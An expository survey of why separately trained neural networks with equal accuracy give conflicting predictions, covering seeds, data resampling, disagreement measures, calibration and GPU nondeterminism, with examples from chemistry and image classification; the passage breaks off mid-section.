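# Neural-network predictions as scientific evidence: dependence on training data and disagreement between separately trained networks

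## Why training the same network twice gives two different predictors

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the description of a molecule or the pixels of a scan, into an output, such as a label or a number. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer program sets by fitting the function to examples with known answers. Chemists, ecologists and medical researchers use these functions to predict things that would be slow or expensive to measure. But the fitting involves chance, and the examples are only some of those that researchers might have collected. A laboratory that runs the same procedure twice usually ends up with two functions that score about equally well but contradict each other on some molecules, patients or images.

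### How training produces a predictor

Supervised training starts from a training set S, a list of examples that each pair an input x with its known answer y. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) give a small and typical case in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained networks on BACE, a public collection of compounds that chemists had tested for the ability to block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. They represented each molecule as 2,048 numbers recording which structural fragments it contains. They used 968 molecules for training and held out 242 as a test set.

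The program first fills the network with random starting weights, so its early outputs are worthless. Then it shuffles the training examples and takes a batch of them, 64 in this case. It runs the batch through the network and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs depart from the known answers. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and the program moves each weight a short way downhill. In the plainest version of the rule,

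new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. (Prastalo and Jablonka used a refinement of this rule, with η at 0.001.) The next batch brings the next correction. One pass through 968 molecules takes about 15 corrections, and thirty passes take roughly 450. After that the weights stay fixed. What remains is a trained network, or predictor: one definite function from inputs to outputs.

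Researchers measure how good the predictor is by running it on the test set, whose examples were not used to fit it, and counting the right answers. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so the score indicates how the predictor will do on new examples from that source but is little guide to its performance on other data.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, list several sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the batches, dropout (switching off randomly chosen parts of the network during training) and data augmentation (adding randomly altered copies of the examples). They also list hardware effects. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and because computers round their sums, the totals can differ in the last digits.

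The deliberate part of this randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by one starting number, the random seed. Seeds of 42 and 43 give different starting weights and different orders of examples, for no reason connected with chemistry. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice. A developer who picks a simpler model to make it easier to interpret knows roughly what that choice will do, but has to train the network to find out what a seed will do.

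These accidents matter because separate runs need not end at the same weights. The BACE network has about 590,000 weights, and 968 training molecules are too few to determine them all. Very many settings of the weights fit those molecules about equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on its starting weights and its sequence of batches.

A trained network's output on input x can be written f(x; S, r), where S is the training set and r covers the random seed and uncontrolled variation in how the machine runs the training. Together, S and r determine the predictor, and changing either generally gives a different one. Retraining means drawing a new r, a new S, or both. S counts as a draw because the 968 molecules are ones that chemists happened to make and test, and a random split then put them in the training set.

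Scientific papers usually report only one training run. Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in the biodiversity domain*, reviewed 61 papers from 2015 to 2021 that applied deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to biodiversity. Forty gave no results from repeated training, and only three fixed the seed for every random step. The same is true of medical papers. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* is unusual in stating openly that all its results come from one training run whose seeds were not recorded. It therefore draws no conclusion from a gain of 0.02 on a standard score for outlining tumours, since changing the seed could produce a gain that large.

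*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, found that 58% of the studies it covered reported fixed seeds, and recommends seed reporting as a minimum standard. A fixed seed lets someone else repeat the same training run, but it does not show how the results would differ with other seeds. Measuring that requires training the network again. Even researchers who specialize in this kind of variation have mostly used three to ten runs, according to Coakley and Gundersen, who ran each of their own 186 experiments 100 times.

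### Equal accuracy, different answers

Because accuracy is an average over a test set, it can stay nearly the same while many individual predictions change. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained their BACE network ten times, each time on a fresh random resample of the 968 training molecules. Mean accuracy was 77.9%, and the accuracy of any two networks typically differed by 1.8 percentage points, or about four of the 242 test molecules. Yet two networks typically gave different labels to 16.1% of the test molecules, or about 39. The changes nearly cancelled in the accuracy figure because about 22 of those molecules were labelled correctly only by the more accurate network and about 17 only by the other.

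Those retrainings changed the training set, but changing r alone is enough to produce conflicting predictions. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained standard image classifiers repeatedly on the same pictures and found that the runs disagreed substantially, even on pictures that had been classified correctly.

Simple counting sets a limit on how far two classifiers can diverge. If they give different labels to the same input, they cannot both be right, so every disagreement uses up at least one error. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates. Then

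share of inputs in conflict ≤ e₁ + e₂,

and when both err at the same rate e, the ceiling is 2e. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can therefore conflict on as many as 20% of cases, which happens when no input defeats both of them. Or they can make identical mistakes on identical inputs and never conflict at all. The accuracy figure is compatible with anything in between.

When there are only two possible labels, the disagreement rate can be calculated exactly. Two networks that are both wrong must give the same answer, so they disagree on a share of inputs equal to e₁ + e₂ − 2b, where b is the share that both get wrong. For BACE, the average error rate is 22.1%, so the disagreement rate can be at most 44.2%. The observed rate of 16.1% implies that both networks in a pair are wrong on about 14% of the molecules, and that each is wrong alone on another 8%. With three or more labels,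 two wrong answers can differ from each other, but the disagreement rate still cannot exceed e₁ + e₂.

An updated classifier can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) considers an update that raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 91%. The update could change as few as one prediction in a hundred, by correcting a single mistake, or as many as 19, by fixing all ten old mistakes and introducing nine new ones.

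Models can reach this ceiling. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points in four groups of 25, sorted by two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. No straight-line rule can label all four groups correctly. The best rules get three right, and there are four such rules, each failing on a different group. Each is 75% accurate, any two conflict on exactly 50 points, and every point is mislabeled by one of the four. More data of the same kind would not break the tie. The example is artificial and its models are far simpler than neural networks, but it shows that equally accurate models need not give the same answers. The share of conflicting labels is the usual starting point for measuring disagreement, though researchers have developed finer measures.

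The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect before the present generation of networks, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs settled into 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. Breiman was mainly concerned with explanation, because when many models fit equally well, it is unclear which one describes nature. Later writers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues focused on cases where models in this set make contradictory predictions, which they named predictive multiplicity. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) argues that the effect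 has become more pronounced as networks have grown, and connects it to underspecification, in which networks with equal test scores behave differently on other kinds of data.

### Repeating, retraining and replicating

Scientists check a result by trying to get it again, which can mean several things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as consistency across studies of the same scientific question that each collect their own data, and generalizability as how far results apply in other contexts or populations.

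Repeatability, the strictest form of reproducibility, means getting the identical result from the same code, data, seed and machine settings. In the notation above, S and r are both fixed. The committee expects exact numerical agreement in many computations, but it considers the limits of such agreement in deep learning an open research area.

Small omissions from a paper can prevent others from reproducing its results. Ahmed, Tchoua and Lofstead, in *Measuring Reproduciblity of Machine Learning Methods for Medical Diagnosis*, tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 88.6% for a network that predicts diabetes. The original paper did not state the batch size, so they guessed 64, trained 100 networks with different seeds, and got accuracies from 54.6% to 78.7%. The original authors then told them that the batch size had been 1. Another hundred networks ranged from 63% to 100%, and they still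 could not reproduce the published figure. These ranges are poor evidence of the seed's effect on training, because the data covered only 719 people, the seed may well have changed who was in the test set, and a perfect score in diabetes prediction suggests a fault somewhere. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to repeat someone else's training run from a written description.

Even perfect repeatability would not resolve the main worry. The committee points out that an undetected error in code produces the same wrong result every time. Similarly, training with a fixed seed will always produce the same label for a molecule, even if nearly every other seed would have produced the opposite one.

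Robustness to retraining means that the scientific conclusion stays the same when the seed or the data sample changes. It falls between the committee's two main terms, because the researchers neither collect new data nor repeat the same computation. Whether a result is robust in this sense depends on what counts as the conclusion. Gundersen, in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. A second experiment may label some pictures differently and still support, by the same statistical test, the claim that one algorithm beats another. That claim is about average performance, so it can hold even when many labels change. "This molecule blocks the enzyme" is a claim about one input, so if that input's label changes, the conclusion changes too, whatever the results on the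 rest of the test set.

Replication involves a new study with newly collected data, so it can expose faults that retraining cannot. If a laboratory's assay wrongly marks a whole family of compounds as active, every resample of that laboratory's data contains the mistake, and the retrained networks may all repeat it. The committee warns that a successful replication does not guarantee the original result was correct, and that a single failure does not refute it.

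### What scientists use the predictions for

How much a reversed prediction matters depends on how the prediction is used. In screening, a network ranks thousands of candidates and a laboratory tests the few at the top. Prastalo and Jablonka describe this use, in which predictions determine which molecule a chemist makes next. These predictions are provisional because an experiment follows, and a false positive wastes some bench time. If a good compound drops off the list after retraining, the loss is harder to notice because nobody tests the compound.

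In other work, researchers use the prediction in place of a measurement. Ecologists use networks to identify and count animals in camera-trap photographs, then use the counts to estimate wildlife populations. Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues warn that a failure to reproduce such methods could lead to wrong estimates and misdirected conservation money. Flips may partly cancel in a total, as they did in the BACE accuracy figures, so the count of a common species could hold steady while the labels on single photographs change. But a report that one photograph shows a rare species depends on a single label, so a flip would change the finding.

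Supporting a claim about mechanism is the most demanding use of a network's predictions. Breiman separated two goals of data analysis, predicting future responses and learning how nature connects inputs to responses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. If a network predicts well which compounds block an enzyme, a chemist may want to conclude that the fragments it relies on do the blocking, but accurate prediction alone does not establish this. In Breiman's small experiment, anyone who had trained the network only once would have had a good test score and one picture of the data, with no sign of the other 31 pictures.

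## How disagreement between networks is measured and what it says about error

The 16.1% conflict rate for the BACE networks is an average over molecules and pairs of networks. A chemist with one candidate molecule needs a different number, and so does a hospital about to replace one network with another. Researchers have defined several measures for these purposes, which can give widely different results for the same networks.

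### Counting conflicting labels

For two trained networks f and g and a test set of n inputs, pairwise disagreement is

D(f, g) = (number of inputs x with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / n.

K networks form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and researchers usually average D over all of them. Prastalo and Jablonka had ten retrained networks, which form 45 pairs. Each network learned from its own resample of the training molecules, so the average D across these pairs estimates cross-sample churn. If the networks share a training set and differ only in their seeds, the same average measures the effect of the seed.

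In this invented example, four networks label five molecules:

| Molecule | True label | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | active | active | active | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | active | inactive | active | active | active | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | inactive | 3 of 6 |
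| 5 | active | active | active | inactive | inactive | 4 of 6 |

Each of the four networks makes one mistake, so each is 80% accurate. A and B conflict on molecules 3 and 4, which gives D(A, B) = 2/5, or 40%. The other pairs conflict at the same rate, except C and D, which never conflict because they make the same mistake. The average over the six pairs is 33%.

The last column shows the disagreement on each input, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define as the share of network pairs that label it differently. That share is 0% for molecules 1 and 2, 50% for molecules 3 and 4, and 67% for molecule 5, and the mean is again 33%. These separate figures are useful because disagreement is often concentrated on some inputs. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on five public datasets. On several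 of them, most test inputs got the same label from nearly every network, and a minority accounted for most of the disagreement. On two image datasets, the disagreement was more widespread.

Marx and colleagues were interested in worst cases. They start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy, and compare it with every model in the Rashomon set R. For them R contains all models of the chosen kind whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a tolerance ε. They then define

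ambiguity = share of inputs x for which at least one model h in R has h(x) ≠ h₀(x),

discrepancy = the largest value of D(h₀, h) for any single h in R.

Suppose A is the baseline and the four networks make up the whole Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of molecules that at least one other network labels differently from A. Here those are molecules 3, 4 and 5, so ambiguity is 60%. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if one other network replaced A. It is 40% here, because no single network differs from A on more than two molecules. Discrepancy cannot exceed 2e + ε, where e is the baseline's error rate. In this example e is 20% and ε is zero, so the upper limit is 40%, equal to the discrepancy.

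Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it. If a fifth network made its one mistake on molecule 1, ambiguity would rise to 80%, while average pairwise disagreement would rise only from 33% to 36%. A small sample of models can therefore miss most of the ambiguity. Marx and colleagues showed this by predicting rearrest from 5,380 records of US defendants. They used linear classifiers, simple models that add up weighted features and can be searched exactly. For each person, a solver looked for the most accurate classifier that would reverse that person's predicted label, and the person counted as ambiguous if that classifier's error was within one percentage point of the baseline's. Ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. When they instead fitted 1,100 classifiers by an ordinary method, they found only 10% ambiguity and 7% discrepancy.

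Nobody can search all the possible weights of a neural network in this way. Apicella and colleagues instead took a pool of trained networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best. This method misses good networks that the training runs did not reach, so it tends to understate ambiguity. Even so, ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, where their networks averaged about 86% accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that ambiguity and discrepancy also depend on which performance score defines "near-best". An ambiguity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance, the score and the number of models used.

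### Probabilities and numerical predictions

Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and report the most likely label. Counting how often two networks' labels differ ignores these probabilities. If one network gives a molecule a 51% chance of being active and another gives it 49%, their labels differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. If the probabilities are 95% and 55%, the labels match, so the difference isn't counted.

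The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If two networks assign probabilities p_c and q_c to each label c, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c),

with the sum running over all labels. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, Prastalo and Jablonka average the two:

symmetric KL = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)].

Symmetric KL is measured here in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is 0.0008 nats for the pair at 51% and 49% and 0.55 nats for the pair at 95% and 55%, although only the first pair predicts different labels.

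Label conflicts and symmetric KL can rank datasets in opposite orders. Of the nine chemistry datasets that Prastalo and Jablonka studied, the one on the heat stability of metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals) had the most label conflicts, at 21.8%, and the lowest symmetric KL, at 0.38 nats. AMES, a collection of compounds tested for causing mutations, had fewer conflicts, at 15.2%, and the highest symmetric KL, at 1.12 nats. This is probably because many of the crystals had predicted probabilities near 50%, where a small shift changes the label, while the networks trained on AMES often gave confident and very different probabilities. Retraining on AMES could therefore change a ranking of candidates by probability more than a chemist would expect from the share of label conflicts.

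In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) found a similar limitation within a single dataset. They trained 100 small networks to distinguish two classes of photograph and compared each one with the average of the other 99. Two networks had similar accuracy and similar label disagreement with the average of the others, but one was unsure about many more photographs, which neither measure showed.

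For numerical predictions, the natural measure is the absolute difference |f(x) − g(x)|, averaged over inputs and pairs of networks. It has the same units as the predicted quantity, so if two networks predict melting points of 140 °C and 152 °C, a chemist can judge whether the 12 °C difference matters. Medical statisticians apply the same idea to risk estimates. Prastalo and Jablonka cite work by Riley and Collins, who refitted clinical models on 1,000 resamples of the patients and found that individual risk estimates often changed considerably. Another measure is the share of estimates that change by at least a set amount. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that 35.3% of breast cancer risk estimates varied by at least 20% across near-best models.

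### Why disagreement can equal error

In many experiments, the rate at which two equally accurate networks disagree has been close to their error rate, although it could be anywhere from zero to twice that rate. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) built on an earlier finding by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal, who trained pairs of models on separate samples of the same kind of data and found that the two models in a pair disagreed on nearly as many test inputs as each got wrong. Counting disagreements requires no true labels, so a laboratory could use it to estimate how often its network errs on molecules that nobody has tested.

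Jiang and colleagues explained the match by calibration, the agreement between confidence and actual frequency. Confidence here is the share of all possible retrained networks that predict a given label. If 70% of them label a molecule active, the confidence is 70%, and the networks are calibrated as a group if 70% of such molecules really are active.

Take the case of two labels, and let p be the share of retrainings that label a molecule active. Two networks drawn at random conflict if one gives "active" and the other "inactive", which happens with probability

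p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Now take all the molecules with the same p. Under calibration a share p of them are active, and a random network mislabels each of those with probability 1 − p. The remaining 1 − p are inactive, and the network mislabels each of those with probability p. Its average error on the group is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

the same as the disagreement. At p = 0.7 both come to 42%. Since the two rates match at every value of p, they also match over the whole test set. The reason is that, within each group, the true labels are distributed exactly like the labels from one more network, so it makes no difference to the rate whether a network is compared with the truth or with another network.

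The match between disagreement and error holds for groups of molecules but can fail badly for single ones. At p = 0.9, two networks disagree on any given molecule with probability 18%, but a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 10% if the molecule is active and 90% if it is inactive. The match also requires that exactly half of each network's mistakes be on molecules the other network also gets wrong. In the invented example, the networks share fewer than half of their mistakes, so they disagree on 33% of molecules but err on only 20%.

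Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on CIFAR-10, on a similar collection with 100 classes, and on photographs of house numbers. They varied settings such as the width of the network and the batch size, and disagreement followed even small changes in error. They had expected two networks trained on identical pictures to agree much more than networks trained on different ones, but disagreement fell only slightly. These figures are for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

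| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 0.098 |
| Order of pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 0.101 |

The last column gives the calibration error, which is how far the population's confidence departs from actual frequencies. Jiang and colleagues proved that the average gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed this number. With a calibration error of 0.044, the gap could be at most 4.4 percentage points, and the observed gap was 1.2.

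Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the guarantee is circular in practice. Measuring the calibration error on new data requires true labels for that data, and a researcher who has those labels can count the mistakes directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the critique. Kirsch and Gal also gave a much shorter proof, based on the fact that average disagreement is the error rate predicted by the networks' combined probabilities. Jiang and colleagues assume a form of calibration so strong that this predicted rate matches the actual rate almost by definition.

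Calibration can be worse on new data than on familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, starting with the test images on which the networks agreed most and gradually adding more contested ones. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and was worse still on images from another source. The guarantee that depends on calibration is therefore weakest for the inputs a scientist would most want to check. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The regularity that Nakkiran and Bansal found seems to be real, and calibration does not fully explain it.

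Disagreement matches error less closely in chemistry. In all nine of Prastalo and Jablonka's datasets, disagreement was about half to three-quarters of the error, so a laboratory that used it to estimate error would have underestimated error every time. One plausible cause is that their resamples came from the same small pool of molecules, and two resamples share about 40% of that pool. Mistaken assay results in the test set would have the same effect, because networks that agree on the right answer would all be counted as wrong.

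The average error rate of two networks is at least half their disagreement rate, and this bound holds without calibration. Agreement does not guarantee a low error rate, because several models may agree on a prediction and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

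Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that standard training runs hardly differ in how good a network they produce, even though retraining changes so many labels. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for several lengths of time, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in the randomness of training. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The highest-scoring run beat the lowest-scoring by 1.4 points, and some runs passed 95%.

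Choosing a seed by its test score mostly selects for luck with those particular test pictures. Jordan split the pictures into two halves and ranked the runs by their scores on one half. On the other half, the top quarter of runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the run that had ranked first did no better than average.

The scores vary because the test set is finite. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify picture i. If a mistake on one picture told nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of test accuracy over n pictures would be

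(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For Jordan's runs this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan proved that the small excess in variance, slightly rescaled, estimates how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points. The figure was almost the same for a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

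The networks' answers on individual pictures varied far more than their overall accuracy. Of the 60,000 networks, 21,736 (36.2%) labeled one CIFAR-10 test picture correctly, so two random runs differ on whether they get it right 46% of the time. Another picture was labeled correctly by 60.7% of the networks. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of networks would get both pictures right, and 21.83% did. Because the chance results on different pictures are nearly independent, they largely cancel in a total over 10,000 pictures. In a longer training setup, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test pictures, or about 519, whereas a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points in accuracy is 15 pictures.

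The BACE scores are consistent with this. Two networks conflict on about 39 molecules, and if a fair coin decided which network was right on each, their scores would differ by five molecules on average. The actual difference was about four, so the scores don't suggest that any of the ten retrainings produced a truly better network. This is reassuring for claims about average performance, but not for a claim about one molecule.

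Jordan also reports cases in which the runs did differ in quality:

- **Short training.** After only four passes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated that of true accuracy at 0.52.
- **Unstable training.** Jordan took two sizes of the language model BERT and trained each further, 1,000 times, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so rerunning the larger one and keeping the best result can bring a real gain.
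- **Large steps.** Doubling the learning rate from its best value barely changed the spread of test scores, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the variance of true accuracy about fivefold.
- **Unfamiliar test data.** Runs that were equally good on ordinary photographs differed noticeably on sketches.

The main result also comes from networks trained on the same 50,000 pictures. Many scientific datasets are a small fraction of that size, and a new sample of data may change a network's quality in ways that a new random seed does not.

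### How many retrainings are enough

The number of retrainings needed depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. A few are enough to estimate the average disagreement over a large test set. Jiang and colleagues found that a single pair of networks usually came close to the long-run average, which surprised them because two networks are far too few to be well calibrated. With ten BACE networks, Prastalo and Jablonka gave a 95% confidence interval of 15.6% to 16.7% for their 16.1% disagreement. That interval is probably too narrow, because they computed it by resampling the 45 pairs of networks, which are not independent, since each network appears in nine pairs. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of the 242 test molecules.

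Other quantities settle more slowly. Apicella and colleagues checked how many networks they needed to estimate the share of a pool that comes within a given tolerance of its best member. They drew 500 random resamples at each pool size, for 80 combinations of dataset and training conditions:

| Networks in the pool | Median standard deviation of the estimate | Median gap from the full-pool estimate |
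|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| 30 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| 75 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

With ten networks, an estimated share of 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. The standard deviation falls roughly with the square root of the number of networks, so using ten times as many cuts it to about a third. The gap in the last column is especially large for small pools, probably because a small pool tends to lack the best networks, which makes the rest look closer to the top than they are. The table shows the size of the Rashomon set and does not directly measure pairwise disagreement. Apicella and colleagues used 100 networks in their study and caution that this may not be enough for other datasets or measures.

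Measuring disagreement on a single prediction takes the most retraining, because there is no test set to average over. If a share p of all possible retrainings would give a certain label, an estimate of p from K networks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For Jordan's picture with p = 0.362, that is 15 percentage points with ten networks and 5 with a hundred. With ten, a researcher could not reliably tell whether most retrainings get the picture right or wrong. Even if ten retrained networks all label a molecule active, up to 26% of retrainings could still label it inactive, at 95% confidence. A hundred unanimous networks would lower that limit to about 3%.

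## How random choices in training change a network's predictions

When the training set stays the same, any difference between two trained networks comes from r, the random part of training. This random part combines several separate draws, and researchers can vary one while holding the rest fixed. In many cases, the networks disagree by almost the same amount whichever draw varies, because training turns even a tiny change into a different predictor. Controlling a single draw would therefore not remove most of the disagreement in these cases.

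### Where the randomness enters

The program usually draws each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, so runs with different seeds start from unrelated weights. The order of examples determines which ones share a batch, and so the direction of each correction to the weights. Data augmentation randomly alters the examples, so on the same pass one run may train on a cat facing left and another on the same cat facing right. Dropout switches off a new random set of units at every step, so even identical batches produce different corrections.

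A programmer can make each of these draws repeatable by setting a seed. Rounding on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most neural-network training, is harder to control, because a GPU may add up a long sum in a different order each time. Suppose a GPU keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the GPU adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

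Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that such rounding differences changed the output of one operation by 0.003%. No seed can reproduce a particular order of addition. Their software had a deterministic mode, but it slowed training by about 15%. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 short training runs of a small network that sorts scientific papers by topic. Although only one GPU operation could vary between runs, all 1,000 ended with different weights. Their losses were similar.

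The same seed may produce different random numbers on different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a test of one random-number function on five GPU models. With the same seed, all five gave identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older GPU began to differ.

### A hundred runs for each source

Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed and trained 100 networks per source, varying only that source. For GPU arithmetic, they turned off deterministic mode instead of changing a seed. The networks were 14-layer image classifiers that reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

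| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Two networks with entirely different starting weights disagreed on about 1,070 of the 10,000 test pictures. Two networks that differed only in how the GPU ordered its sums disagreed on about 1,050. Varying all four sources of randomness together did not increase the disagreement. These networks were wrong on about 10% of the pictures, so disagreement was again close to the error rate, regardless of which sources varied.

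The image classifiers did not use dropout, so Summers and Dinneen tested it in a small language model that predicts the next word of newspaper text. When they changed the seed for dropout and a related random operation, the trained models disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions. Changing the starting weights gave the same figure, and changing both gave 17.4%.

For the last row of the table, they changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Everything else was identical, including the arithmetic. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.3 after the second and 10.4 after the third. By the end of training, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But across 100 networks that each started with one such change, pairs disagreed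 on 10.6% of the pictures. For the language model, the figure was 17.7%.

This explains why the rows are so alike. The one-weight change already causes nearly the full amount of variation, and any source that alters the weights, however slightly, causes at least as much.

### How training amplifies a small difference

Suppose two runs differ only by a small gap in one weight. Each correction moves the weight by η times the slope of the loss, and the slopes differ slightly because the weights do. If c is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weight changes, then after one correction

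new gap ≈ (1 − ηc) × old gap.

c is positive where the loss curves upward like a bowl, and the gap then shrinks as long as the steps are not too large. If the loss curves downward, c is negative and the gap grows with every batch. A gap that grew by 5% per batch would be a billion times larger after about 425 batches, or a little over four passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size Summers and Dinneen used.

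A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, has a loss shaped like a single bowl. When Summers and Dinneen made the one-weight change in linear classifiers, no predicted test labels changed. The same change produced 23.4% disagreement in networks with one fully connected hidden layer. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (Snapp and Shamir, 2021) reports conflicting predictions in even simpler cases, with artificial data and a single nonlinearity (a step that bends the network's output away from a straight line). The amount of conflict depended on the kind of nonlinearity.

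Ordinary adjustments to training did little to prevent the amplification. Disagreement stayed between 10.6% and 11.4% when Summers and Dinneen varied the length of training from 50 to 2,000 passes. Lower learning rates, a different update rule and a cap on the size of corrections did not help either. Disagreement did fall as width increased, from 40.8% of the pictures for networks an eighth of the standard width to 3.8% for networks eight times the standard width. But wider networks also tend to be more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement.

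### The early unstable phase

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when in training a small difference has the most effect. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy by a small, controlled amount. They then continued training both copies with the same batches and random draws, using deterministic arithmetic, so any later divergence came from that one change.

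To compare the finished copies, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checked whether the mixtures had a higher training loss than the copies. If the loss does not rise between the copies, they lie in the same valley of the loss. A rise, called a barrier, means they are in different valleys.

At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% or a change to a single weight was enough to produce large barriers in a 20-layer image classifier. The same disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a disturbance about a tenth the size of the starting weights produced any barrier. With a constant curvature, the gap formula would give steady exponential growth, but the observed growth did not follow that pattern. The formula therefore shows how amplification can begin but does not describe its whole course.

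Two copies can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering of neurons that would bring the copies together, but the barriers remained. They concluded that the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better search might have found a match.

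Barriers are also an imperfect guide to predictions, because two networks in the same valley can still label individual pictures differently. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the random draws differ. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the draws differed from the start, even though 50 passes is far longer than the unstable phase that Kwok and colleagues found. The results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the draws keep differing until training ended. Making the first few hundred steps identical would therefore not make the predictions identical.

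Several changes to the training procedure lowered the barriers:

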